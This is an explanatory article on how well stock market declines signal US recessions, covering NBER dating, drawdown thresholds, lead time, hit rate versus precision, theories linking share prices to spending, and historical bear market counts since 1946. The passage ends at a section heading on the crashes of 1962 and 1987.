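# Stock prices as recession signals: what they anticipate and how they are scored

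## What a recession is, and what counts as a stock market signal

A recession is a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. Many people look to the stock market for warning of one, and share prices are convenient for this because exchanges publish them throughout the trading day and do not revise them later. Official figures on output and employment, by contrast, appear weeks after the period they describe and are often revised. Investors also set prices with future profits in mind, so a fall in prices may reflect trouble that has not yet reached the official figures. Testing whether falling prices give usable warning requires dates for both the recessions and the signals, and both are harder to determine than they seem.

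### Dating recessions

In the United States, the accepted recession dates come from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organisation. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee identifies the months in which economic activity peaked and reached its trough, and the recession is the period between them. According to the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, the committee weighs depth, diffusion (how widely the fall spreads) and duration. A downturn has to meet each criterion to some degree, but an extreme result on one can offset a weak result on another. The committee classed the 2020 downturn as a recession, even though it lasted only two months, from a peak in February to a trough in April, because it was so deep and widespread.

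The committee consults six monthly series: real personal income less government transfers, payroll employment, employment measured by a household survey, real consumer spending, real manufacturing and trade sales, and industrial production. It has no formula for combining them, though in recent decades it has put most weight on income and payrolls. The series seldom turn in the same month. In *The business cycle dating process*, Robert Hall, who chaired the committee from 1978 to 2024, treats this as the basic problem of dating. In the 1990 recession, for example, the committee placed the peak in July, when real income peaked, while other series turned at other times. Such disagreements are also common in real time. Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026), a blog post, found US output running well ahead of the labour market indicators in late 2026, even after the annual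 revision of the industrial figures had narrowed the gap.

Newspapers often use a simpler test, two consecutive quarters of falling real gross domestic product (GDP). Most US recessions meet it, but the 2001 recession did not. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* rejects the rule because GDP is only one measure of activity, two tiny declines would satisfy the rule without amounting to a significant fall, and the committee wants monthly dates. The committee also gives equal weight to gross domestic income, which measures the same total by adding up incomes and sometimes differs from GDP.

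The rule's result can also change when GDP figures are revised, which matters to anyone testing a signal against past recessions. In 2022 official data showed US GDP falling for two quarters in a row, and a long public argument followed about whether the country was in recession. Two years later the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles US GDP, revised the second of those quarters from an annualised fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3% (*2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts*, 2024). *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (Axios, 2024) called the episode "a statistical illusion". The figure may have changed again, because a later BEA update (2026) reopened the estimates for every quarter from early 2021 to early 2026.

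Jeffrey Frankel's *What Determines when a Recession is a Recession?* (Belfer Center, 2020) gives two more cases. Britain had a recession in 2011–12 that disappeared when statisticians revised the figures in 2013. The opposite happened in the United States in 2008. When the NBER announced that December that a recession had begun a year earlier, the published figures still showed higher GDP in both of the first two quarters of 2008 than at the end of 2007. Almost all other advanced economies still use the two-quarter rule, although Japan's government considers a wider set of indicators. The euro area has its own committee, within the Euro Area Business Cycle Network (EABCN), whose definition falls between the two approaches. It requires a significant decline across the whole area, usually visible as at least two successive quarters of shrinking GDP and employment.

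### Being in a recession and starting one

The NBER counts the peak month as the last month of the expansion, so the recession that followed the February 2020 peak began in March. A recession ends at the trough, when activity stops shrinking, even if it is still low. The 2007–09 recession ended in June 2009, but payroll employment did not pass its earlier high until May 2014.

The committee waits to announce a date until it is confident that it will not have to change it, and it has never changed one since its creation in 1978. It has announced six peaks, with delays of four to twelve months.

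| Peak | Trough | Peak announced | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | July 1980 | June 1980 | 5 |
| July 1981 | November 1982 | January 1982 | 6 |
| July 1990 | March 1991 | April 1991 | 9 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | 8 |
| December 2007 | June 2009 | December 2008 | 12 |
| February 2020 | April 2020 | June 2020 | 4 |

In 1991 and 2020, the committee declared that a recession had begun only after it had ended, and in 2001 it did so in the recession's final month. A signal can therefore be useful either for predicting that a recession is about to start or for detecting one that has started but that the committee has not yet confirmed.

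Researchers testing a signal have to choose whether it should identify months when the economy is in recession, the month a recession starts, or whether one will start within the following year, because the base rates (how often each happens when nothing else is known) differ widely. The NBER dates 12 complete recessions between the trough of October 1945 and the trough of April 2020, a span of 894 months. The economy was in recession for 124 of those months, or about 14%. Only 12 months, a little over 1%, were the first month of a recession. From a randomly chosen month, the chance that a recession would start within the following year was about 16%. A signal that switches on halfway through a long recession looks accurate when tested on whether the economy is in recession that month, even though it is worthless for predicting the start.

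### What a stock index measures

A stock index tracks the combined price of a chosen list of shares. The S&P 500, the usual measure of the US market, covers about 500 large companies and weights each by its market value. The Dow Jones Industrial Average has only 30 companies, and the Nasdaq composite is made up heavily of technology companies. Weighting by value lets a few very large companies move the whole index. The Associated Press, in *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), attributed both the year's gains and the slide of November 2026 to artificial intelligence stocks, whose size gives them a disproportionate influence.

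A stock index is a poor match for the NBER's diffusion criterion, which requires a recession to spread across the economy. An index can drop sharply because investors have changed their minds about one industry. It also leaves out companies without listed shares and reflects profits that listed companies earn abroad.

The standard way to describe a fall is the drawdown, the percentage by which the index stands below its highest level so far:

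drawdown = 1 − (current level ÷ highest level to date)

An index that has fallen from a peak of 5,000 to 4,500 has a drawdown of 10%. Market commentators call a drawdown of 10% or more a correction and one of 20% or more a bear market. Veiga (2026), in *A 10% drop for the stock market is unnerving*, cites the research firm CFRA's count of 25 corrections that stopped short of 20% and 14 bear markets in the S&P 500 since 1946. The index fell an average of 14.1% in those corrections and 32% in the bear markets.

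The 10% and 20% thresholds don't come from economic theory. Taylor notes in *Why 20%?* that the S&P 500 has had five declines of 19% since 1957, in 1976, 1990, 1998, 2011 and 2018, and that in four of them another major US index fell by at least 20%. The 1990 decline accompanied a recession. The S&P 500 stopped just short of 20% while the Dow fell 21.2%, so whether a test finds a bear market alongside that recession depends on which index it uses.

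Some definitions also set a minimum duration. According to an article in The Conversation, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, defines a bear market as a fall of 20% lasting at least two months, but many analysts ignored the two-month condition in March 2020, when the S&P 500 lost 34% within weeks. There is even less agreement about when a bear market ends. Some investors declare a new bull market once prices have risen 20% from their low. According to Randewich (2022), the company that runs the S&P 500 waits for a new record high before dating the end of the bear market back to the low.

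### Which price to use

Whether a fall crosses a threshold can also depend on which prices are used. Most published drawdowns use closing prices, the last of each trading day, which can miss larger falls during the day. On 7 April 2025, during a sell-off over new US tariffs, the S&P 500 fell as much as 4.7% before closing 0.2% lower. Choe and Veiga (2025), in *What is a bear market?*, put that close 17.6% below the February record. The day's low works out at about 21% below the record, so the index had entered a bear market by intraday prices but not by closing prices.

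Inflation and dividends can noticeably change the measured size of a longer decline. Suppose an index falls from 100 to 82 over a year in which companies pay dividends worth 2 points and consumer prices rise 8%. The price index shows a drawdown of 18%, a correction. With dividends included, the investor has 84, a loss of 16%. Adjusted for inflation, the 82 is worth about 76 in the previous year's money, so the real price drawdown is 24%, which would count as a bear market. With both adjustments, the loss is 22%. News reports nearly always use the plain price index, whereas long-run studies often use real returns, and a list of bear markets based on one will not match a list based on the other.

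### Reading a signal as it happens

The invented series of month-end index closes below shows why timing is the harder problem. In this example, the economy peaks in July, so August is the first month of recession, and the dating committee announces the peak the following February.

| Month | Close | Drawdown | What an observer could conclude then | What hindsight adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 110 | 0% | Record high | The bear market starts here |
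| April | 106 | 3.6% | Ordinary dip | |
| May | 98 | 10.9% | Correction | |
| June | 102 | 7.3% | Partial recovery | |
| July | 97 | 11.8% | Correction | The economy peaks |
| August | 91 | 17.3% | Correction | The recession begins |
| September | 87 | 20.9% | Bear market | |
| October | 84 | 23.6% | Bear market | The bear market ends here |
| November | 93 | 15.5% | Rally of unknown meaning | |
| December | 101 | 8.2% | Up 20% from the low | |
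| February | 112 | 0% | New record high | The July peak becomes official |

In hindsight, share prices turned down in March, four months before the economy did, but nobody could have acted on that in March, when the index stood at a record. The bear market line gave a signal at the end of September, two months into the recession. The correction line gave one at the end of May, two months before the recession began. But the index had recovered part of the loss by June, and an observer in May could not have told this fall from the many that go no further. CFRA counts 39 declines of at least 10% since 1946, of which 25 ended before reaching 20%.

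A useful measure of how early a signal comes is its lead time, the time from when the signal could be read to the start of the recession. In this example, the lead time is two months for the 10% line and minus two months for the 20% line, meaning the second signal could be read only two months after the recession began. The four months between the market's high and the economy's peak are not the lead time of either signal, though articles about how well the market predicts recessions often quote that kind of figure.

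Real episodes can be just as awkward to score. *The Darkest Hour* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 17 March 2020) reported that the S&P 500 had entered a bear market the week before. The economy had peaked in February, so the signal came in the first month of the recession and gave no advance notice. It still came almost three months before the committee's announcement on 8 June, although by then falling employment had made the recession obvious.

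### Three questions for any signal

Before using share prices to predict recessions, a forecaster has to ask how often the signal is right. This means counting the recessions it caught, the recessions it missed and its false alarms, because a signal can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who said every month from 1945 to 2020 that the economy was not in recession would have been right 86% of the time but would have missed every recession.

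A signal is also judged by its lead time, measured using only what was known on the day, and by whether it adds anything to what forecasters already know from payrolls, incomes and other indicators. The benchmark for this last test is the term spread, the usual measure of the yield curve, which is the yield on long-term government bonds minus the yield on short-term ones. Forecasters have long treated a negative term spread as one of the more dependable warnings of recession.

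In November 2026 the S&P 500 was down 10% from its October high, while the BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put growth at an annual rate of 4.3%. The growth figure covers July to September, before share prices fell, so the two figures are consistent. A forecaster who starts from the post-war average, a chance of about one in six that a recession begins within a year, has to decide how much, if at all, a correction of that size should change the estimate.

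## Why share prices might fall before output does

A share is worth the payments its owner expects to receive, discounted to today, and those payments depend on the economy. Investors notice cancelled orders and unpaid bills before statisticians count them, so share prices should fall before output does, or at least before official figures show the fall. This is the case for raising recession odds when share prices fall. Each step is partly true, but prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with a recession, and a recession can start before prices have moved much.

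### What a share is worth

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, list the idea that share prices reflect discounted future earnings among the basic reasons for expecting asset prices to help forecasters. In symbols:

P = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

P is the price today, D₁ is the payment investors expect next year, D₂ the payment the year after, and so on. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors require for holding the share, including compensation for risk. If investors expect payments to grow at a constant rate g, the sum simplifies to P = D₁/(r − g).

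Suppose a company pays out all its profit. Investors expect a profit of 5 per share next year and growth of 3% a year after that, and they require a return of 8%. The share is worth 5/(0.08 − 0.03) = 100. The table gives three ways for the price to fall by 20%.

| | Profit next year | Growth after that | Discount rate | Price | Price ÷ next year's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3% | 8% | 100 | 20 |
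| Lower profits | 4 | 3% | 8% | 80 | 20 |
| Higher discount rate | 5 | 3% | 9.25% | 80 | 16 |
| Slower long-run growth | 5 | 1.75% | 8% | 80 | 16 |

In the lower-profits case, investors expect profits to be 20% lower in every future year, which is bad news about the company and, if it applies to most companies, about the economy. With a higher discount rate, they expect the same profits as before but will only hold the share at a price that gives them 9.25% a year. This can happen without any change in the economy. Slower long-run growth is bad news about the distant future. Randall Kroszner, an economist at the University of Chicago, said in ABC News' *Stock Drops Don't Always Accurately Indicate Recession* that a new view of growth over the next 10 or 20 years can move share prices a lot without any fall in output soon.

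An ordinary recession, by contrast, hardly changes the value the formula gives. If the company's profits run 20% below the expected path for two years and then return to it, the share loses less than 2% of its value. Even two years without profit would lower the value by only about 9%. A short recession alone therefore can't explain a 20% fall in the share price. Investors must also expect lasting damage or require a higher return.

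### Which kind of news moves prices

Campbell, Giglio and Polk (2010), in *Hard Times*, split the unexpected movements in US share prices since 1929 into two parts:

unexpected return = cash-flow news − discount-rate news

Cash-flow news is a change in the payments investors expect, and discount-rate news is a change in the future returns they expect. The split is close to an accounting identity, because a lower price today must go with lower payments or higher returns later. The present value premise is therefore almost impossible to refute, but a forecaster cannot tell from it alone whether expected payments or expected returns have changed.

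Campbell and colleagues built a statistical model that forecasts returns from variables such as the price-earnings ratio and the extra yield on risky corporate bonds. They treated revisions to those forecasts as discount-rate news and attributed the rest of each price movement to cash flows. The S&P 500 fell 39% between March 2000 and September 2002, mainly because discount rates rose. It fell 44% between September 2007 and March 2009, mainly because expected profits fell. Company accounts are consistent with this, since earnings kept rising for three quarters after the market's 2000 peak but fell sharply in the later bust. The researchers attribute only two other falls since 1929 mainly to cash-flow news, those at the onset of the Great Depression and in the recession of 1937–38.

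The split between cash-flow news and discount-rate news depends on the method. Some versions of the Campbell model attribute the plunge in share prices in late 2008 to discount rates, and another attributes it to profits. Chen and Zhao (2007), in *What Drives Stock Price Movement?*, instead used analysts' forecasts to measure expected cash flows, and found that cash-flow news far outweighed discount-rate news over horizons longer than three years.

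Forecasters can't ignore discount rates either. In *Harbingers of Recessions* (2014), the International Monetary Fund economists Bluedorn, Decressin and Terrones point out that investors take on more risk in expansions and less in contractions. The return they require therefore tends to rise as the economy weakens. A fall in prices that comes entirely from discount rates may accompany a recession, as much of the 2000–02 fall did, or it may reflect a brief drop in investors' willingness to take risk.

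### Whether prices move first

Dividends depend on the economy. Kroencke's *Recessions and the stock market* (2022) covers 42 recessions in 14 countries since 1951, excluding those that came with financial crises. Inflation-adjusted dividends fell by an average of 13% in the first year of a recession, while share prices fell by about 30%. In the nine US recessions in the sample, dividends fell by only about 5%.

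The evidence on timing is weaker. The ratio of share prices to dividends fell 5.6% in the two quarters before the average recession began, but this may reflect how the ratio is measured. Researchers usually add up dividends over the previous 12 months and take the share price on the last day of the quarter. Suppose a company pays 1 a month and its shares trade at 100. In October the dividend drops to 0.8 and the price to 80. At the end of December the price is down 20%, but the 12-month dividend total has fallen only 5%, from 12 to 11.4. Averaging the share price over the same 12 months gives 95, also a fall of 5%, so the ratio doesn't change and the apparent lead disappears. When Kroencke averaged the real data this way, the ratio no longer fell significantly before recessions.

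The early fall can still be useful because a forecaster can see today's price today, so it may be the first figure to turn. But this advantage comes from fast measurement rather than foresight, and it is small. Using ordinary end-of-quarter prices, Kroencke found that shares fell by about 4%, far short of a correction, in the two quarters before a recession and by nearly 30% in the year or so after it began. Bluedorn and colleagues also found that share price changes in the G7 economies from 1970 to 2012 led output growth by up to a year, most strongly by one quarter, but the correlations were low.

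Investors also appear slow to recognise recessions. *Late to Recessions* (Gómez-Cram, 2022) found that returns stay predictably negative for several months after a recession starts, and that analysts' forecasts are consistent with the same slow reaction. If investors had recognised the recession at the start, prices would have dropped at once instead of drifting down. Professional forecasters don't seem to see much further ahead. Kroencke found that around six US recessions they cut their growth estimates sharply for the current quarter but much less for three quarters ahead. Share prices' lead is therefore mostly over official statistics, so they are more useful for detecting a recession that has already begun than for predicting one.

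### Bear markets without lower profit forecasts

If some falls come from profits and others from valuations, a forecaster might try to give less weight to the second kind. The forecasting firm Capital Economics proposed such a rule when explaining why it considered the fall of early 2025 a false signal. According to *Economist asks* (2025), an Investing.com article, the firm argued that bear markets have preceded recessions only when analysts cut their earnings forecasts and later events justified the cuts. It said that in 1987 and 2022, for example, the S&P 500 fell only because investors paid less for each dollar of expected earnings, and no recession followed.

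Two cases are weak evidence. If four in ten bear markets came without a recession, whatever the reason, two picked at random would both lack one about one time in six. The rule is also hard to apply in real time, because nobody knows when profit forecasts are cut whether later events will justify the cut. And because recessions reduce profits, requiring the cuts to prove correct comes close to requiring a recession.

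A lower price-earnings ratio does not always mean that profits are safe. In the table above, the ratio falls from 20 to 16 when the discount rate rises, but it falls just as far when investors expect slower growth beyond the next year. In the 2000–02 bear market, reported earnings kept rising for three quarters after share prices peaked. An observer in 2000 could have attributed the fall in prices to valuations alone, yet a recession began the following spring. This case casts some doubt on the rule but does not refute it, because Capital Economics looked at analysts' forecasts rather than reported earnings. A bear market is probably more worrying when profit forecasts are also falling, but it may still do harm without that if lower share prices themselves reduce spending.

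### How a crash could itself cut spending

Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021), in *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, distinguish two reasons why spending might fall after share prices do. One is a leading indicator effect, in which prices predict a fall in income that was coming anyway. The other is a direct wealth effect, in which people spend less because their shares are worth less. The difference matters for forecasting because, if crashes cause recessions, even a crash without bad news about profits is a warning.

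Bluedorn and colleagues describe several routes by which this could happen:

- **Household wealth.** People who own shares become poorer and can borrow less, so they spend less.
- **Tobin's q.** This is the market value of a company's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a factory costs 100 to build and the stock market values a similar one at 120, building is worthwhile. If the market value drops to 90, buying an existing factory is cheaper, and investment falls.
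- **Collateral.** Companies whose assets lose value have less to borrow against, which limits what they can invest.
- **Bank balance sheets.** Banks lose capital when their assets fall in value. A bank that keeps 10 of capital for every 100 of loans and loses 2 has to raise new capital or cut its lending by 20.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues tested the household route by comparing US counties. When the national market rises, counties whose residents own a lot of shares gain more wealth than others. If people spend more as their shares gain value, local businesses such as shops and restaurants should hire more in those counties, while factories selling to the whole country should not. The data matched both predictions. The response implies that households spend about 3.2 cents more a year for each extra dollar of stock wealth, so a family that loses $20,000 on its shares would spend about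 $640 less a year.

"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" estimates that a 20% rise in share prices increases hours worked across the economy by at least 0.7% within two years if the central bank does not respond. If falls have the opposite effect, a 20% fall would reduce hours by at least 0.7%. By comparison, output fell about 4% relative to its trend in Kroencke's average recession. The estimate leaves out company investment and bank lending, but the loss of household wealth alone seems more likely to slow an economy than to push it into recession.

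### The disputes over 1929 and 2008

Romer argued in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990) that the crash of October 1929 made people unsure of their future income, so they put off buying durable goods such as cars. Spending on durables fell drastically in late 1929, while spending on perishable goods rose slightly. Uncertainty explains this pattern better than a simple loss of wealth, which would give households no reason to buy more perishables. Forecasters also sounded less sure of themselves after the crash.

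The NBER dates the economy's peak to August 1929, two months before the stock market crash, so the crash may have deepened the downturn but did not start it. Campbell and colleagues attribute the fall in share prices at that time mainly to lower expected profits, but they say it is also possible that investors and consumers were reacting to the same bad news.

Farmer (2011), in *The Stock Market Crash of 2008 Caused the Great Recession*, argued that the crash, set off by falling house prices, caused the recession. In Farmer's theory, demand depends on wealth rather than income, so a loss of wealth leads to job losses. Farmer estimated the link between share prices and unemployment on data up to 1979 and used it to predict unemployment afterwards. Rosnick, writing for CEPR, a Washington think tank, reproduced the results and found that removing share prices from the model improved the forecasts.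 Rosnick also started Farmer's model at the end of 2007 and fed in the unexpected share price movements that followed. Unemployment in the model reached only 5.2% in 2009, while actual unemployment rose to about 10%.

Farmer (2015), in *The Stock Market Crash Really Did Cause the Great Recession*, accepted that the original model forecast badly and blamed a shift in the long-run relationship between share prices and unemployment. A new version, which used only quarterly changes, forecast better than the model without share prices at every horizon up to three years. At the end of 2007, as the recession was starting, share prices added almost nothing to the forecast. A year later, with the crash in the data, the new version predicted the rise in unemployment over the next four quarters about correctly, while the model without share prices underpredicted it by two percentage points.

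Farmer's tests show that the stock market "Granger-causes" unemployment, which means only that past share prices improve a forecast based on past unemployment. This does not establish what caused the recession. For 1953–79, the result disappeared once Farmer included the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, although share prices helped to predict that yield.

Farmer concedes that two accounts fit the data. In the "fundamental" account, investors learned in autumn 2008 of something that would damage profits and jobs, so prices fell. In the "animal spirits" account, nothing fundamental had changed, but fear pushed prices down, households spent less, and profits then fell as investors had feared. Farmer prefers the animal spirits account, mainly because he can't think of a plausible fundamental event.

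A second CEPR post, responding to a draft of the new paper, accepted that share prices can help to forecast unemployment but suggested that the success in late 2008 may have been a fluke. The forecast assumed that the market would stay low, but the market rebounded strongly in 2009 and 2010. The post also noted that Farmer had not shown how much output falls because share prices have fallen, and how much share prices fall because investors expect lower output.

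The county evidence suggests that Farmer's effect is too large. In Farmer's simulation, a sudden 30% drop leads the market to halve and unemployment to rise from 4.5% to 18%. Scaling up the lower-bound estimate of Chodorow-Reich and colleagues to a 50% fall gives a loss of just under 2% of hours worked. Company investment and bank lending could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. The crash more likely deepened a recession that was already under way, though no one has established by how much.

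### When a correct warning looks false

Farmer argues that, "in the absence of central bank intervention", a big crash will bring a major recession within a year. But central banks do intervene. In late 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, more than doubled the monetary base, the money it creates directly, and in 2009 it bought $800 billion of mortgage-backed securities. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite an analysis of Fed meeting transcripts that found many of its policymakers believe falling share prices reduce spending and jobs. A crash may therefore lead the central bank to act and so prevent the recession.

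Suppose ten crashes would each have led to a recession if the central bank had done nothing, but it cuts interest rates every time and prevents six of the recessions. The record would contain four recessions and six false alarms, even though all ten warnings were correct. The record would be the same if only four of the crashes had anything to do with a coming recession and the central bank never reacted.

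Chodorow-Reich and colleagues note that if monetary policy keeps total demand steady, national data may show no link between share prices and consumption even when the wealth effect is strong. Comparing counties avoids this problem because they all face the same interest rates. No similar comparison is possible for a single national crash, and the 1987 crash, which came without a recession, is consistent with either a weak wealth effect or a strong one that policy offset. Anyone defending a failed signal can claim that a rescue must have prevented the recession, so the claim needs evidence that a particular action was large enough and came soon enough.

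After an eleventh crash, the odds of recession are 40% under either history, as long as the central bank behaves as it did before. If it can't, for example because inflation is too high for it to cut rates, the odds depend on why the earlier false alarms happened. A recession is certain if rescues explain them, but the odds are still 40% if the signal was simply unreliable.

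## False alarms and missed recessions under the bear market rule

The best-known criticism of share prices as a recession signal is a joke by the economist Paul Samuelson. In *Newsweek* on 19 September 1966, he called the claim that market downturns had predicted four of the last five recessions an understatement: "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions!" He added that the mistakes "were beauties" (p. 92, quoted in O'Toole 2017, *stock market saying?*).

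After the crash of October 1987, the brokerage Merrill Lynch told its clients that the market had predicted 19 of the last 11 recessions. The Los Angeles Times' *Market Not the Best of Barometers* reports that the firm had found 19 sharp drops since 1929, eight of them without a recession, and wanted to calm people by showing that a crash does not guarantee one. The firm also named two recessions, in 1946 and 1980, that the market had failed to anticipate. By this count, 11 drops came with recessions, but the market anticipated at most nine of the 11 recessions. Either some recessions came with more than one drop, or the firm added its eight false signals to the 11 recessions to get 19.

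### Hit rate and precision

Samuelson's joke and the claim it mocked measure different things. Comparing signals with recessions gives four possible results:

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Hit | False alarm |
| No signal | Miss | Correct silence |

hit rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses)

precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Signalling four of the last five recessions is a hit rate of 80%, which false alarms cannot lower because it counts only recessions. If the market gave nine signals and signalled all five recessions, its hit rate was 100%, but its precision, the share of signals followed by a recession, was 5/9, or 56%. Most recessions can therefore follow a fall in share prices even if most falls do not precede a recession. A forecaster who has just watched prices fall needs to know the precision. The hit rate matters more in a calm market, for judging how often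 recessions arrive without warning.

Samuelson didn't explain how he counted to nine, and the S&P 500's history doesn't make his method clear. *Stock Market Historical Tables* (Yardeni, Abbott and Quintana, 2022) lists every fall of 10% or more in the index's closing prices since 1928. The five recessions before Samuelson's column started in 1945, 1948, 1953, 1957 and 1960, and all but the first came with a fall of at least 10%. That fits the claim he was mocking. But the index fell by at least 10% 14 times between the start of 1946 and the column. Five of these falls reached 20%, and only two of those five, in 1948–49 and 1957, came with a recession. One of the other three was still under way when the column appeared. It ended on 7 October 1966, more than three years before the next recession began.

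### Siegel's count since 1802

Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, made a much longer count in *The Behavior of Stock Returns Around N.B.E.R. Turning Points* (1991). His signal was an 8% fall in a stock return index that includes dividends.

| | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of 8% or more | 38 | 12 |
| No such fall | 3 | No count |

The hit rate is 38/41, or 93%, and the precision is 38/50, or 76%. The last box is empty because there is no natural unit for counting periods with neither a fall nor a recession, but the two rates don't depend on that count.

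Seven of the 12 false alarms came after the Second World War, and the NBER dates only nine recessions between the end of the war and 1991. Precision after the war was therefore at most 9/16, or 56%, assuming a fall preceded all nine. Through the end of the war, it was at least 29/34, or 85%.

The difference is partly because the economy used to spend far more time in recession. By the NBER's dates, it was in recession 45% of the time between 1854 and 1919 (an average of 21.6 months of every 48.2-month cycle), against about 14% since 1945. A fall in share prices on a random date in the 19th century therefore had a good chance of landing near a recession even if prices carried no information. For a forecaster today, the post-war 56% is a better guide than the overall 76%.

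Siegel's count of signals also looks low. Yardeni and colleagues list 29 falls of at least 10% between 1946 and 1990, while Siegel's figures imply at most 16 falls of at least 8% over roughly the same years. Siegel probably used monthly data, which miss short falls, and counted several falls before one recession as a single hit. Daily prices would give more false alarms.

Even the number of recessions since 1802 is uncertain. Advisor Perspectives (2018) cites a later edition of Siegel's book, in which 43 of 47 recessions followed a fall of 8%, a hit rate of 91%. Only three recessions began between 1990 and 2018, so at least three of the six extra ones must come from changes to the list of earlier recessions. The NBER's monthly dates start in 1854, so recessions before then have to be dated from another chronology.

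Siegel was mainly interested in predicting share prices from recessions. Investors who could foresee the economy's turning points four months ahead would have earned an extra 4.7% a year after adjusting for risk. That gain makes a good recession forecast worth having, but it is not evidence that share prices provide one.

### The record since 1946

The table below lists every fall of at least 18% in the S&P 500's closing price since 1946. All the falls except the last come from Yardeni and colleagues, and the economic peaks come from the NBER.

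| Market high | Market low | Fall | Economic peak during the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1946 | October 1946 | 26.6% | None |
| June 1948 | June 1949 | 20.6% | November 1948 |
| July 1957 | October 1957 | 20.7% | August 1957 |
| December 1961 | June 1962 | 28.0% | None |
| February 1966 | October 1966 | 22.2% | None |
| November 1968 | May 1970 | 36.1% | December 1969 |
| January 1973 | October 1974 | 48.2% | November 1973 |
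| September 1976 | March 1978 | 19.4% | None |
| November 1980 | August 1982 | 27.1% | July 1981 |
| August 1987 | December 1987 | 33.5% | None |
| July 1990 | October 1990 | 19.9% | July 1990 |
| July 1998 | August 1998 | 19.3% | None |
| March 2000 | October 2002 | 49.1% | March 2001 |
| October 2007 | March 2009 | 56.8% | December 2007 |
| April 2011 | October 2011 | 19.4% | None |
| September 2018 | December 2018 | 19.8% | None |
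| February 2020 | March 2020 | 33.9% | February 2020 |
| January 2022 | October 2022 | 25.4% | None |
| February 2025 | April 2025 | 18.9% | None |

A fall counts as a hit here if a recession began during it. Also counting recessions that began within a year after the market's low would not change any result, because the shortest gap between a false alarm's low and the next recession is 14 months, from December 2018 to February 2020. The NBER has not announced any peak later than the one in February 2020. It has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, so the falls of 2022 and 2025 can reasonably count as false alarms.

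At the conventional 20% threshold, there have been 13 bear markets. Eight came with a recession and five did not, for a precision of 62%. There were 12 recessions over the same period, so the hit rate is 67%. The four missed recessions began in 1953, 1960, 1980 and 1990, when the largest nearby falls in stock prices were 14.8%, 13.6%, 17.1% and 19.9%.

If the threshold is lowered to 18%, the rule also signals the 1990 recession but gives five more false alarms. The next table shows the precision at each threshold and how the two latest falls changed it.

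| Threshold | Falls up to 2021 | With 2022 | With 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 of 12 (67%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| 18% | 9 of 17 (53%) | 9 of 18 (50%) | 9 of 19 (47%) |

Thresholds further from 20% show the trade-off more clearly. At 10%, the hit rate up to October 2022 is 100%, because all 12 recessions came with a fall of that size. But there were 43 such falls, so crediting each recession with one fall gives a precision of only 28%. The correction of November 2026 was also a fall of this size, and prices were already recovering by the first trading day of December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). At 30%, five of six falls came with a recession, a precision of 83%, but the rule misses seven of the 12 recessions. A forecaster who waits for a 30% fall also gets the signal later than one who acts at 20%.

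### Why published counts disagree

Published counts for the same market vary widely, mostly because they define a bear market differently or cover different years. Morningstar's *Do bear markets lead to recessions?* (2022) found that recessions accompanied five of the six previous bear markets in the past half century, or 83%. Lowering the threshold to 18% added four falls, only one with a recession, which reduced the share to six in ten. Morningstar counted two of those six recessions as mild and concluded that the odds of a "truly bad outcome" were 40%. Its ten falls exclude the 1976–78 decline, which was 19.4% on the S&P 500, probably because Morningstar used its own index of US shares.

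Brookings' *Stocks and the economy* (2016) counted seven bear markets in 50 years, with 1966 and 1987 the only false alarms. It also concluded that every recession had come with a bear market, but by its 20% definition the recessions of 1980 and 1990 had none. CIO's *Bear Markets and Recessions Don't Always Go Together, Says Stovall* (2022) reports CFRA's count of 12 bear markets and 12 recessions since 1948, with three of each occurring without the other, so the hit rate and precision are both 75%. These counts are consistent only if the 1990 decline is classed as a bear market.

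The number of false alarms also depends on the rule for ending a bear market. Yardeni and colleagues treat the falls of 1946 and 1948–49 as separate because the index rose 20.8% in between. Fox Business' *History of bear markets since 1929* treats the whole period from May 1946 to June 1949 as one bear market. Under that dating, the 1946 false alarm becomes part of a hit, because a recession began in late 1948. The Los Angeles Times' *It's not your imagination* (2008) reported that Standard & Poor's had counted 11 bear markets since 1937, while Ned Davis Research, using a different method, had counted 21.

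Market Index's *3 things you should know about recessions and bear markets* gives the lowest count of false alarms, citing the research firm TS Lombard's claim that only three bear markets in the past century came without a recession, in 1966, 1987 and 2022. But the S&P 500's closing prices also show bear markets outside the NBER's recession dates in 1946 and 1962, and five more between 1933 and 1942. Tully (2020), in *The stock market is usually a poor predictor of recessions*, counted only falls of 20% within six months and still found that five of the 11 cases since 1937 did not foreshadow a recession.

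### How much a dozen cases can tell

Even with an agreed definition, there are too few cases to estimate precisely how often a large fall in stock prices comes with a recession. Morningstar counted ten falls of at least 18%, six of which came with a recession. If every such fall has the same chance of coming with a recession, independently of the others, the 95% confidence interval for that chance is roughly 26% to 88%.

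The longer record narrows the range only a little. Eight hits in 13 bear markets give a precision of 62%, with an interval of 32% to 86%, and nine hits in 19 falls of at least 18% give 47%, with an interval of 24% to 71%. These intervals are too wide to establish that the 20% threshold is more precise than the 18% one. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the falls of 1962 and 1966 came in the same long expansion and an economy's behaviour can change over 80 years.

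### Crashes without a recession: 1962 and 1987

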